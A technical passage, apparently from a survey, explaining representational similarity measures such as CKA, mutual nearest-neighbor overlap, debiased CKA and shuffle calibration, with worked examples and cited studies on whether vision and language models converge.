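Noise has the opposite effect, as the previous section showed with the limit of √(k/n) for a signal in k directions and n probe inputs. Strong random noise in many units makes all inputs about equally far from each other. The table of similarities then has large values on its diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, which hides the signal's structure. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* shows how to detect this case by predicting each model's activations from the other's with a linear map. The clean model's activations explain only about k/n of the variance in the noisy model's, or 1% for 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, but the noisy model's activations predict the clean model's perfectly because they still contain the signal.

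### From one dataset to another

CKA scores depend on the probe inputs in general, and outliers are the extreme case. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how consistent CKA scores are across ordinary datasets. They computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 image models on each of 23 datasets, which included everyday photographs, textures and medical scans. Then they correlated the scores from each dataset with the scores from every other.

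The correlation between scores on different datasets averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Squaring the average suggests that scores on one dataset account for a little over half of the variation in scores on another. A pair of models that is more similar than most on one dataset will usually be more similar than most on another, but there are many exceptions. The correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the scores, which also shifted between datasets. Scores were fairly stable for pairs with very high or very low averages and varied most for pairs in the middle of the range.

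How well scores carried over from one dataset to another depended mainly on what the models were trained to do. Scores were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They were least consistent when one model was trained to classify labeled images and the other to match images with text. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models of the last two kinds learn features fitted to the categories seen in training, and that these features may be of little use on other images. Architecture mattered little, and model size somewhat more. Scores on aircraft photographs and medical scans agreed least with scores on the other datasets, so a score computed on everyday photographs is a weak guide to how two models compare on tissue samples.

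There is less evidence for language models, but it points the same way. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA for 276 pairs of language models on four sets of prompts: encyclopedia text, two sets of mathematics problems, and questions that test truthfulness. Scores from the encyclopedia text agreed relatively poorly with scores from GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets. On the encyclopedia text, scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. The lowest was between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, although models from the same family generally scored higher with each other. It would be surprising if these two really were the least alike of all the pairs, so it would be worth checking whether a few dominant directions or prompts in one of them explain the low score.

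### Removing outliers, changing kernels and adding probe sets

The three invented models show what the simplest remedies can do. For the RBF kernel, σ is a multiple of each model's own median distance between inputs:

| Pair | Linear | Linear, third input removed | RBF, σ = median | RBF, σ = 0.2 × median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (differ only on the third input) | 0.005 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
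| B and C (agree only on the third input) | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| A and C (little in common) | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

Removing the outlier gives the answer most people would expect for all three pairs. To find outliers in a real layer, a researcher can plot the inputs' values on the first principal component, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The values formed two separate groups in networks with a block structure and one group in networks without it. A fixed cutoff is unreliable, since 14 of 128 images were dominant in one of their networks and 2 of 128 in another. The dominant inputs can also differ between the two models, so the researcher has to check both. Since the outliers are part of how the models respond, it is best to report the score with and without them.

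RBF kernels help less than the table's first row suggests. The narrow kernel scores A and B as nearly the same, but it also gives 0.74 to A and C, because it treats almost every input as unlike every other in all the models. This inflation is extreme with only five inputs. Davari and colleagues found a similar trade-off with two artificial clusters of 10,000 points each. When they moved one cluster away from the other, CKA soon fell below 0.2 for the linear kernel and the wider RBF kernels. CKA did not change with σ at 0.2 times the median distance, but that bandwidth was the least accurate of the three that Kornblith and colleagues tried in their layer-matching test. Nguyen and colleagues found that dominant images affected every kernel they tried, though the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks. Ciernik and colleagues found similar variation across datasets with linear and narrow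 RBF kernels.

The corrected versions of CKA from the previous section, such as the debiased one in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), do not protect against outliers. Nguyen and colleagues used a corrected estimate throughout, and Davari and colleagues used one when they altered their network, but the dominant images and the carrot still appeared.

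The most direct way to check whether a CKA score depends on the dataset is to compute it on several probe sets that contain different kinds of input. Someone who claims that one pair of models is more alike than another can check whether the order holds on every set. More photographs from the same dataset would add little, since Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. Davari and colleagues also advise using more than one measure. One option is to compare only which inputs are nearest neighbors, since an input that moves far away then loses its own neighbors but cannot outweigh all the others.

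## Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) replaces CKA's full table of similarities with a short list for each probe input. The researcher finds each input's k nearest neighbors in one model, finds them again in the other, and counts how many inputs appear on both lists. The score is the average share of neighbors in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

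N_A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbors in model A, not counting i itself, and N_B(i) is the same set in model B. The vertical bars count the inputs in both sets. Here is the calculation with k = 1 for models A and B from the previous section, which differ only in the position of the third input:

| Input | Position in A | Nearest neighbor in A | Position in B | Nearest neighbor in B | Same neighbor? |
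|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | input 2 | 0 | input 2 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | input 1 | 1 | input 1 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | input 2 | 103 | input 5 | no |
| 4 | 7 | input 3 | 7 | input 5 | no |
| 5 | 12 | input 4 | 12 | input 4 | yes |

Three of the five inputs keep the same nearest neighbor, so the score is 0.6, while linear CKA was 0.005. Model C, which put the inputs at 7, 0, 103, 12 and 1, shares no nearest neighbors with B, so their score is 0, although their CKA was 0.97.

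A single distant outlier lowers the score by about 2/n, which is 0.4 with five inputs and 0.002 with a thousand. Half of the drop comes from the outlier's own neighbor list. The other half comes from the roughly k lists that used to include it, each of which loses one of its k matches.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the measure widely known by using it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to argue that models are converging. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, hardly matters.

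mKNN can be confused with an older technique called "mutual nearest neighbors". *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines that technique as matching items across two sets by pairing those that are among each other's nearest neighbors. This requires distances between one model's representations and the other's. mKNN measures distances only within each model, so the two layers can have different widths.

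### What the score keeps and discards

With Euclidean distance, mKNN depends only on which inputs are closest to which. Like linear CKA, it is unchanged by rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, but it is also unchanged by anything else that keeps every neighbor list the same. Stretching a single unit can change it. In the cat, dog and truck example, multiplying model B's second unit by ten lowers its mKNN with model A from 1 to 1/3 at k = 1, because truck becomes the nearest neighbor of both cat and dog.

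The score doesn't depend on the order of neighbors within a list or on how distant clusters are arranged. Suppose a model places its inputs in two distant clusters of eleven. At k = 10, every input's neighbors are the other ten members of its cluster. If a second model has the same clusters but shuffles the inputs within one of them, the score is still 1. Moving a whole cluster also leaves the score at 1, as long as it stays far from the other.

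Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap also ignores how far away the neighbors are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* measures how much this matters by putting both models' distances on a common scale and giving each shared neighbor a weight between 0 and 1 for how closely the models agree on its distance. A neighbor whose distance differs by 10% gets a weight of 0.91 at the loosest setting, 0.39 at the next, and almost 0 at the third. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the average score at these settings fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its unweighted value. Weights of at most 1 can only lower the score, but the drop to 5.8% shows that these models seldom agree on a neighbor's distance to within about 1%.

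### The choice of k and of the probe set

The score measures only the closest relationships when k is small and broader groupings when k is large. For models A and B, it is 0.6 at k = 1, 0.4 at k = 2, 0.67 at k = 3 and 1 at k = 4. The last value is meaningless because every list then contains all the other inputs. Unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average by chance, as the next section explains.

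Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about 1,000 inputs, so each list covered the nearest 1%. A fixed k creates a sharp cutoff. If two inputs at almost the same distance swap tenth and eleventh place, the overlap can drop by a tenth, but if the first and tenth neighbors swap, it stays the same. A tie between tenth and eleventh place leaves the list undefined unless the researcher adds a rule for breaking it.

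Each input's neighbor list also depends on the other inputs in the probe set. If the set contains one photograph of a beagle and one of a terrier, the two will probably be neighbors in any good image model. If the set also had a hundred more beagles, the terrier would drop off the first beagle's list. With the same k, a larger set therefore tests whether models agree on finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports large drops in the score between a vision model and a language model when the set grows to a million or more inputs.

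Averaging mutual nearest-neighbor (mKNN) scores over batches of a large dataset does not reliably give the score for the whole dataset, because an input's nearest neighbors in a batch may not be its nearest neighbors in the whole dataset. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) compared batched scores with exact ones in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* and found that the error for mKNN stayed high however many batches they averaged.

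### How dot products let outliers in

Many implementations treat the inputs with the largest dot products as the nearest neighbors, because dot products are quick to compute. But a dot product grows with the length of the representations, so an input whose representation is far from the origin can appear to be near almost every other input.

In the five-input example, adding 1 to every position in both models changes no distances and ensures that no input sits at zero. Model A's positions are now 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, and inputs 1 to 4 each have their largest dot product with input 5. In model B, input 3 is now at 104, and every other input has its largest dot product with input 3. Only input 3, the outlier, has the same nearest neighbor by dot product in both models, so the score falls from 0.6 with distances to 0.2 with dot products.

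Soares and colleagues ran this test on a larger scale. They used two sets of representations, one of 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and one of a trained image model's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They compared each set with a copy in which they had moved 2% of the points in random directions, by increasing multiples of the average distance between points. They ranked neighbors by dot product with k = 10 and averaged 20 runs. Both mKNN and CKA fell to nearly 0 on both sets, although 98% of the points were identical.

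At k = 10, one outlier can take only one of the ten places on each list, so it lowers the score by little more than 0.1. But if 2% of 1,000 inputs are outliers, about half of those 20 should have a large positive dot product with any given input, which is enough to fill all ten places.

When Soares and colleagues switched to Euclidean distance, mKNN stayed near 1 even with extreme outliers. This agrees with the earlier estimate that each outlier lowers the score by about 2/n, so displacing 2% of the inputs should lower it by about 0.04.

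Scaling every representation to length 1 first also prevents the problem, because the neighbor with the largest dot product is then also the closest. Huh and colleagues did this when they compared vision models with language models, and they also cut off extreme activation values, so the collapse does not apply to their scores. However, the score then depends on angles, which can change when the same vector is added to every representation.

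Soares and colleagues caution that Euclidean distance does not guarantee robustness. In a space with many dimensions, points scattered over a sphere of radius r are mostly about 1.4r from each other but only r from the center. An input that moves to the center therefore becomes the nearest neighbor of nearly all the others, which brings mKNN close to 0 at k = 1 and lowers it by about 0.1 at k = 10. Checking whether any input appears on far more than k nearest-neighbor lists can reveal this problem.

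### Cycle-kNN and CKNNA

Cycle-kNN measures how often neighbor links between two models lead back to the input they started from. It finds an input's k nearest neighbors in model B, then the k nearest neighbors of each of those in model A. The input passes if it appears in at least one of these second sets of neighbors, and the score is the share of inputs that pass. With k = 1, input 4's nearest neighbor in B is input 5, and input 5's nearest neighbor in A is input 4, so input 4 passes. Inputs 1 and 2 also pass, so three of the five inputs pass and the score is 0.6.

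*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes cycle-kNN as stricter than mKNN, but this depends on k. An input passes if just one of its neighbors leads back to it, so at k = 10 it can pass even if the other nine don't. At k = 1 the test is so strict that a model can score below 1 against itself. Model A, for example, scores 0.4. Input 3 is one of the inputs that fail, because its nearest neighbor is input 2, whose own nearest neighbor is input 1. A cycle-kNN score below 1 therefore doesn't prove that two models differ.

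Centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA) is CKA restricted to neighbors. If K and L are the two models' tables of centered dot products, then

CKNNA = Σ_shared KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ_A Kᵢⱼ² × Σ_B Lᵢⱼ²)

The numerator of CKNNA sums over the pairs in which j is among i's nearest neighbors in both models. The sums in the denominator cover the neighbor pairs of A and of B separately. When k includes every input, CKNNA equals CKA. Huh and colleagues show that replacing every product in the numerator with 1 turns the numerator into mKNN multiplied by n and k. CKNNA lies between CKA and mKNN because it uses only neighbors but also accounts for how similar they are.

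Published versions of CKNNA differ. The definition in Soares and colleagues' paper uses only shared pairs in the denominator as well as the numerator, so neighbors that appear in just one model don't lower the score. For models A and B, with k = 1 and Euclidean neighbors, that change alone would raise the score from 0.58 under the formula above to 0.93. A CKNNA score is hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it gives the formula.

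### Comparing rankings of distances

Soares and colleagues propose two measures that use the order of distances but not their size. The triplet similarity index (TSI) compares whether the first of three inputs is closer to the second or to the third. The score is the share of all such triplets for which the result is the same in both models. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) uses four inputs and compares whether the first two are closer together than the last two.

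If ties are rare, both indices average 0.5 for unrelated models, regardless of width or the number of inputs. They also limit the effect of outliers under any definition of distance. If 2% of the inputs move, about 94% of triplets (0.98³) contain none of them and cannot change. TSI stayed close to this limit in the outlier experiment. The corresponding limit for QSI is about 92%. This protection is weak in small sets. Models A and B agree on 16 of 30 triplet comparisons, a TSI of 0.53, because the third input takes part in 18 of the 30.

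Without ties, TSI equals 1 exactly when mKNN equals 1 at every k. It is at most the average of the mKNN scores over all values of k, weighted by k. For models A and B, that average is (1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.67) / 6, or 0.57.

QSI also detects changes of scale between separate groups. Suppose a model places four inputs at 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, and a second model moves the last to 1,001. Every input still ranks the other three in the same order, so TSI is 1. But the last two inputs are farther apart than the first two in the first model, and the two gaps are equal in the second, so QSI falls to 1/3.

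The indices take little compute to estimate, since about 18,400 random triplets give TSI to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of inputs. But most triplets compare two inputs that are both far from the first. With 1,000 inputs, only about 2% of an input's comparisons involve any of its ten nearest neighbors, so TSI is a poor substitute for mKNN when those neighbors matter most. Real scores can also be close to the baseline. Soares and colleagues give an example of 0.57 between images and text, meaning that 57% of comparisons agree, while unrelated models would average 50%.

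### When to use it

Lu and colleagues recommend neighbor-based measures for questions about local structure in meaning. Search is a clear example. Many search systems store a representation of every document and return the documents whose representations are nearest to the query's. Suppose a company whose system shows ten results wants to replace the model that produces the representations. If the two models' mKNN over the document collection is 0.7 at k = 10, switching models will change, on average, three of the ten results of a search for documents similar to a given one. The company should use its own collection as the probe set and the search system's definition of distance. The score doesn't measure whether the new results are better or worse.

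mKNN is the wrong measure if the system depends on the distances themselves. A filter that marks two documents as duplicates when their distance is below 0.2 could fail completely after the switch, even with an mKNN of 1, because the new model might place every pair of documents twice as far apart.

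## The scores that unrelated models get by chance

On most similarity measures, two models with nothing in common do not score 0. One way to find their score is to shuffle the rows of model B's activation table while keeping model A's fixed, so that A's response to one input is paired with B's response to another, and then recompute the measure. The average score over all such random pairings is the measure's *chance level*.

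The cat, dog and truck example is small enough to try every pairing. CKA was 0.46 between model A and the version of model B whose second unit gives values ten times larger. These are the scores for all six orders of B's rows:

| Rows of B placed beside A's cat, dog and truck | CKA |
|---|---|
| cat, dog, truck (correct) | 0.46 |
| cat, truck, dog | 0.88 |
| dog, cat, truck | 0.16 |
| dog, truck, cat | 0.98 |
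| truck, cat, dog | 0.26 |
| truck, dog, cat | 0.67 |

The average is 0.57, so the correct pairing scores below chance, even though each model is a linear map of the other. Three probe inputs is unrealistically few, but chance levels are also high with thousands of inputs if the layers are wide enough.

### Where CKA's chance level comes from

CKA multiplies the matching entries of two centered tables of dot products, K and L, and adds up the results. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, so it is never negative. Shuffling the inputs of one table changes which diagonal entries of K and L are paired, but diagonal entries are still paired only with each other, so their products are never negative. The off-diagonal entries add a little more on average, because centering makes every row add up to zero, which forces their mean to be negative in both tables.

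The exact amount comes from averaging L over all shuffles. If T is the sum of a table's diagonal, every diagonal entry of the average is T_L / n, and every other entry is −T_L / (n(n − 1)). Multiplying by K and adding up gives T_K × T_L / (n − 1). Dividing by the sizes of the two tables, as CKA always does, gives

chance level of CKA = √(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

D is the model's effective dimension, T² / ‖K‖², which is the participation ratio in Davari and colleagues' formula. D equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and d when d directions share it equally. In the example, D is 1.10 for model A and 1.18 for the stretched model B, and √(1.10 × 1.18) / 2 is 0.57.

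Statisticians knew this formula long before anyone applied CKA to neural networks. Josse and Holmes give it in *Tests of independence and Beyond* (2013) for the RV coefficient, a measure of association between two tables that dates from the 1970s and is identical to linear CKA. They conclude that an RV value is not informative on its own.

Preprocessing can change the chance level. A layer with one component of variance 10 and ten of variance 1 has an effective dimension of 3.6. Removing the large component, perhaps to stop it from dominating the score, raises the effective dimension to 10. Doing this to two such layers nearly triples the chance level.

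Differences in effective dimension can also make one model look much better than another. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines two image encoders, IMPALA and FPN, for agents that play simple video games. In one game, the CKA between an encoder's responses to training levels and its responses to new levels was 3.44 times as high for IMPALA as for FPN. When each encoder's CKA was divided by its own chance level, IMPALA's result was only 1.14 times as high as FPN's, and in one of three training runs it was lower.

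### How width inflates the score

Suppose every unit in both models produces independent random numbers. If each model has d units and we use n inputs, the effective dimension of its activations is about nd / (n + d). This is less than d because accidental correlations give some directions more variance than others. The chance level of CKA is therefore about d / (n + d). If the models have different widths, d_A and d_B, it is about 1 / √((1 + n/d_A)(1 + n/d_B)).

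| Width of both layers | Chance level with 1,024 inputs | Inputs needed for a chance level of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 2,432 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 19,456 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 77,824 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 155,648 |

Trained layers usually have lower chance levels than this, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The chance level depends on the layers' effective dimension rather than their width, so two layers with an effective dimension of 20 have a chance level of 0.02 on 1,024 inputs.

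The inflation also affects models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues construct two models that share part of their signal and prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however small the shared part. For n inputs and layers of width d, the score in their construction is about (d + cn) / (d + n), where c is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give. With c = 0.25 and 1,024 inputs, the score is 0.63 at a width of 1,024 and 0.92 at a width of 8,192. Subtracting the chance level leaves 0.13 and 0.03. Dividing these remainders by the distance from the chance level to 1 gives 0.25 in both cases, which is why corrections usually include this division.

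### Debiased CKA

The diagonal entries inflate the score, so one remedy is to delete them. Josse and Holmes describe how Smilde and colleagues did this for the RV coefficient in 2009. In one simulation, Smilde and colleagues gradually strengthened the correlation between two initially unrelated tables. The modified score rose from 0 to 1, while the original rose only from 0.85 to 0.99. In another simulation, unrelated tables with 20 rows and 100 columns had modified scores around 0, whereas the formula d / (n + d) predicts 0.83 for the original. A small bias remained because centering had already mixed each diagonal entry into the rest of its row.

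Debiased CKA deletes the diagonal first and then centers the table with adjusted divisors. If rᵢ is the sum of row i after the deletion and t is the sum of the whole table, each off-diagonal entry becomes

Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ) / (n − 2) + t / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

and the diagonal stays at zero. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary CKA. The result can be slightly negative, and its average over all shuffles is exactly 0.

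*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* tests ordinary and debiased CKA on two tables of random numbers. Both tables had 1,024 rows. One had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed near 0. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, and its expected value, calculated with the formula for unequal widths, goes from 0.07 to 0.71.

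The same study compared two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for correctly paired data than for shuffled brain data with fMRI, and no higher with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was 0 for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data. Its fMRI scores also matched a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. Debiased CKA showed no resemblance for MEG, so the ordinary MEG scores came entirely from the shape and structure of the data.

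### When the units are only a sample

Brain recordings cover a small fraction of the neurons in a region, and this introduces an error in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. The denominator compares each model with itself, so every recorded unit meets its own copy, which inflates the denominator. The numerator compares two different sets of units and has no such matches. On average, the debiased score is the true CKA multiplied by about

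1 / √((1 + (D_A − 1)/q_A)(1 + (D_B − 1)/q_B))

where q is the number of recorded units and D is now the effective dimension of the full population. Take two identical populations with an effective dimension of 300. A recording of 200 units from each gives about 0.40 instead of 1, and a recording of 50 units gives 0.14.

Chun and colleagues remove the products of each unit with itself as well as those of each input with itself. They tested the resulting estimate on electrode recordings from two monkeys by comparing two separate groups of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal, where the true CKA should be 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both far too low and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Chun and colleagues also correct a misreading of the random-number test, in which debiased CKA gives 0 for unrelated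 tables of any width. It does so because it corrects for the limited number of inputs, but it still depends on the number of units when the true similarity is above 0.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, find the same underestimate for CCA and propose a way to remove the noise that causes it. Xiong and colleagues combine both corrections to estimate the squared centered kernel distance, the measure related to CKA that was described earlier. The estimate is unbiased, and its error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow. The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so natural images do not necessarily need more samples than simple patterns.

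For artificial networks, the right correction depends on the question. Debiased CKA is enough for a researcher who can read every unit in two layers and wants to compare those layers. The estimator for sampled units measures the similarity between the unlimited populations from which the units might have come. When Gröger and colleagues applied it to two models with a shared signal and separate noise, its score stayed near the maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. This happens because the noise in individual units averages out over an unlimited population, leaving only the shared signal.

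### Chance levels of other measures

If two models are unrelated, model B's list of an input's k nearest neighbors is a random choice from the n − 1 other inputs. Each neighbor on model A's list therefore has a k / (n − 1) chance of also being on B's, so the average mKNN score is k / (n − 1). At k = 10 and n = 1,024 this is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for CKA on random features of width 1,024.

The formula for the chance level does not include width, which is set by the model. It uses k and n, which the researcher chooses and can keep fixed across models. For a single input, the overlap varies by about 0.03 around the chance level. An average over a thousand inputs varies much less, so even an average score of 0.03 can be clear evidence of a relation between two models. Increasing k to 100 raises the chance level to 0.10.

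Gröger and colleagues measured how other scores behave when two unrelated tables get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed:

| Measure | Score for unrelated tables as width grows |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rises toward 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rises |
| CCA, mean correlation | Peaks when width is close to the number of inputs, then falls |
| PWCCA | Approaches its maximum once width reaches the number of inputs |
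| SVCCA | Changes little |
| RSA with rank correlation | Stays near 0 |
| mKNN | Stays at k / (n − 1) |

With an RBF kernel, CKA approaches 1 for any two models as the bandwidth shrinks, which is why models A and C scored 0.74 in the five-input example.

### The best of many layer pairs

Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting the highest score also inflates the result. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 layer pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. If the scores of unrelated layers varied independently around a common average, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above it, and the highest of 2,304 about 3.5. Deeper models would therefore score higher even if no layer of one resembled any layer of the other. The real effect is smaller because neighboring layers are similar to each other, but it still grows with the number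 of pairs.

This effect shrinks as the number of inputs grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that debiased CKA has a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))) over random pairings, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs the standard deviation is 0.0014, so 3.5 standard deviations add only 0.005, compared with 0.10 for 50 inputs.

For ordinary CKA, the larger problem is that layers have different chance levels. Suppose that on 1,024 inputs, most layers in two models have an effective dimension of 20, but one layer in each has 300. Most layer pairs then have a chance level of 0.02, but the pair of high-dimensional layers has a chance level of 0.29. That pair will tend to have the highest score even if another pair has more in common. Deeper models are usually wider too, so the two kinds of inflation tend to occur together.

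### Calibration by shuffling

Debiased CKA solves the problem of width for a single measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any measure:

1. Compute the score for the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's table and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

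If the observed score is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.55, the calibrated score is 0.07 / 0.45, or 0.16. An observed score of 0.54 becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. Two unrelated models get a calibrated score above 0 at most 5% of the time, because only ten of the 201 ranks lie above the threshold. A limit stricter than 5% raises the threshold and slightly lowers the calibrated scores. The procedure also gives a p-value, the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the observed one, which cannot go below 1/201, or 0.005, with 200 shuffles.

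If the researcher reports the maximum over layer pairs, each shuffle has to produce a maximum too. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same new order of inputs to every layer of model B, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs, and keeps the highest. The threshold then comes from these 200 maxima and the observed one.

Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of unrelated random tables with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns, drawn from a normal distribution and two distributions with more extreme values. Raw CKA rose with width, as the formula predicts. The calibrated scores stayed at 0 for every measure and distribution, and the false positive rate was at or below the intended 5% for every size. When they added a common signal to both tables, the detection rate rose quickly with the strength of the signal.

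A second test used pairs of made-up models with 2 to 128 unrelated layers, each layer eight times as wide as the number of inputs. The maximum raw CKA score across layer pairs grew with the number of layers. Calibrating the maximum removed this growth, but calibrating each pair's score before taking the maximum did not, because the maximum still selects the pair that scored highest by chance.

The correction also adapted to width in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models from two families on the same 1,024 images, pairing models that differed in width but shared their architecture, data and training objective. The CKA threshold rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

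Shuffling the inputs is fast because it only reorders a table of similarities that the computer has already built. On a graphics card from 2017, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for mKNN. Procrustes and the CCA family take longer, since each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition. The threshold was stable after about 50 shuffles, but the calibrated scores needed 100 to 200.

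For CKA on a single pair of layers, calibration and debiasing gave nearly the same results, with and without a shared signal. The methods differ in what else they correct:

| Method | Inflation from width | Choice of the best layer pair | Units that nobody recorded | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | Yes | Only differences in chance level between layers | No | CKA |
| Chun and colleagues' estimator | Yes | Only differences in chance level between layers | Yes | CKA and close relatives |
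| Calibration of one score | Yes | No | No | Any |
| Calibration of the maximum | Yes | Yes | No | Any |

Xiong and colleagues make the same point about unrecorded units, arguing that setting the zero point by resampling cannot correct for a biased sample of inputs or neurons. Calibration also removes much of the rise in CKA with model size that some researchers had taken as evidence for convergence, though Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself reverse a trend.

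### What shuffling assumes

Calibration assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, so that if the models were unrelated, the correct pairing would be no more likely to score high than any other. This fails when inputs come in groups. Suppose the probe set has ten frames from each of 100 videos. Almost any model represents frames from one video similarly, and the correct pairing keeps these groups together, while a shuffle scatters them. The shuffled scores are then too low, and so is the threshold. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups or moving whole groups at once, depending on the structure of the data.

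*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* shows how misleading an unrestricted shuffle can be. The paper uses CKA to compare 1,024 frames from training levels with 1,024 frames from new levels, so no two paired rows show the same frame. The scores were still 13 to 86 standard deviations above those from shuffled rows, and in one game shuffling reduced them by a factor of 5.6 to 7.0. This happened because paired rows came from the same moment in the game. Comparing training frames with other training frames from the same moments gave the same score.

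Even with exchangeable inputs, a calibrated score above 0 shows only that the two models are related in some way. Given enough inputs, two models would pass the test even if all they had in common was information about which photographs are dark. Comparing the models with untrained networks, as Khaous and Wisniewski did for speech, helps separate the similarity the models learned from the similarity already present in the inputs.

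## Why measures disagree about whether vision and language models converge

Two models can look almost identical by one measure and completely different by another. In the two invented pairs below, every model has a single unit, so a list of positions describes it completely:

| Pair | Positions in one model | Positions in the other | Linear CKA | mKNN, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster pair | 0, 1, 3, 100, 101, 103 | 0, 3, 1, 100, 103, 101 | 0.999 | 0 |
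| Stretch pair | 0, 1, 3, 7, 12 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 0.78 | 1 |

In the cluster pair, both models put three inputs near 0 and three near 100. The gap between the clusters accounts for 99.9% of each model's variance, so hardly anything else affects CKA. But within each cluster, the models place two inputs in opposite order, which changes every input's nearest neighbor. For example, the input at 0 is closest to the second input in one model and to the third in the other. Raising k to 2 makes each input's neighbor list contain the rest of its cluster, so the swap no longer affects the overlap, which rises from 0 to 1.

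In the stretch pair, both models keep the inputs in the same order, and every input after the first is closest to the one before it, so all the nearest neighbors match. But in one model the gaps between successive inputs grow about tenfold at each step, so the last input accounts for 79% of its variance, compared with 56% in the other model. CKA falls to 0.78 because it takes the size of distances into account.

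Since 2024, five groups of researchers have compared largely the same vision and language models and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the models converge. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the groups measured similarity.

### The original claim and its evidence

Comparing a vision model with a language model requires probe inputs that both can process. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from WIT, a dataset taken from Wikipedia. The vision model receives the picture, the language model receives its caption, and the two representations fill the same row of the two tables. They computed mKNN at k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better had higher overlap with vision models. Huh and colleagues inferred that models approach a common representation of reality as they improve, whatever kind of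 data they learn from.

*Back into Plato's Cave* reports an overlap of 0.135 between the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and the vision model DINOv2 on these inputs, which is low but far above the chance level of 0.01 for unrelated models. On average, the two models share between one and two of an input's ten nearest neighbors.

The experiment also tested less than the theory behind the hypothesis predicts. Huh and colleagues analyze idealized learners that give two inputs a higher similarity the more often they occur together, relative to chance. Any two such learners end up with the same similarities, apart from an added constant, so they agree on every distance. The experiment tested only whether models agree on which ten inputs are nearest to a given input.

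### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues turn this gap into a general account of the dispute. They define a criterion as a pass-or-fail test of two models. It names a relation among the inputs, such as the lists of nearest neighbors, and a tolerance for how much the models may differ on it. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. For exact agreement, the main relations can be ranked from strongest to weakest:

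| Relation that both models must share | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The theory of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, apart from a common scale factor | Linear CKA |
| All squared distances, apart from a scale factor and an added constant | RSA with ordinary correlation |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA with rank correlation |
| For each input, the order of the others by distance | Triplet similarity index |
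| For each input, its k nearest neighbors | mKNN |

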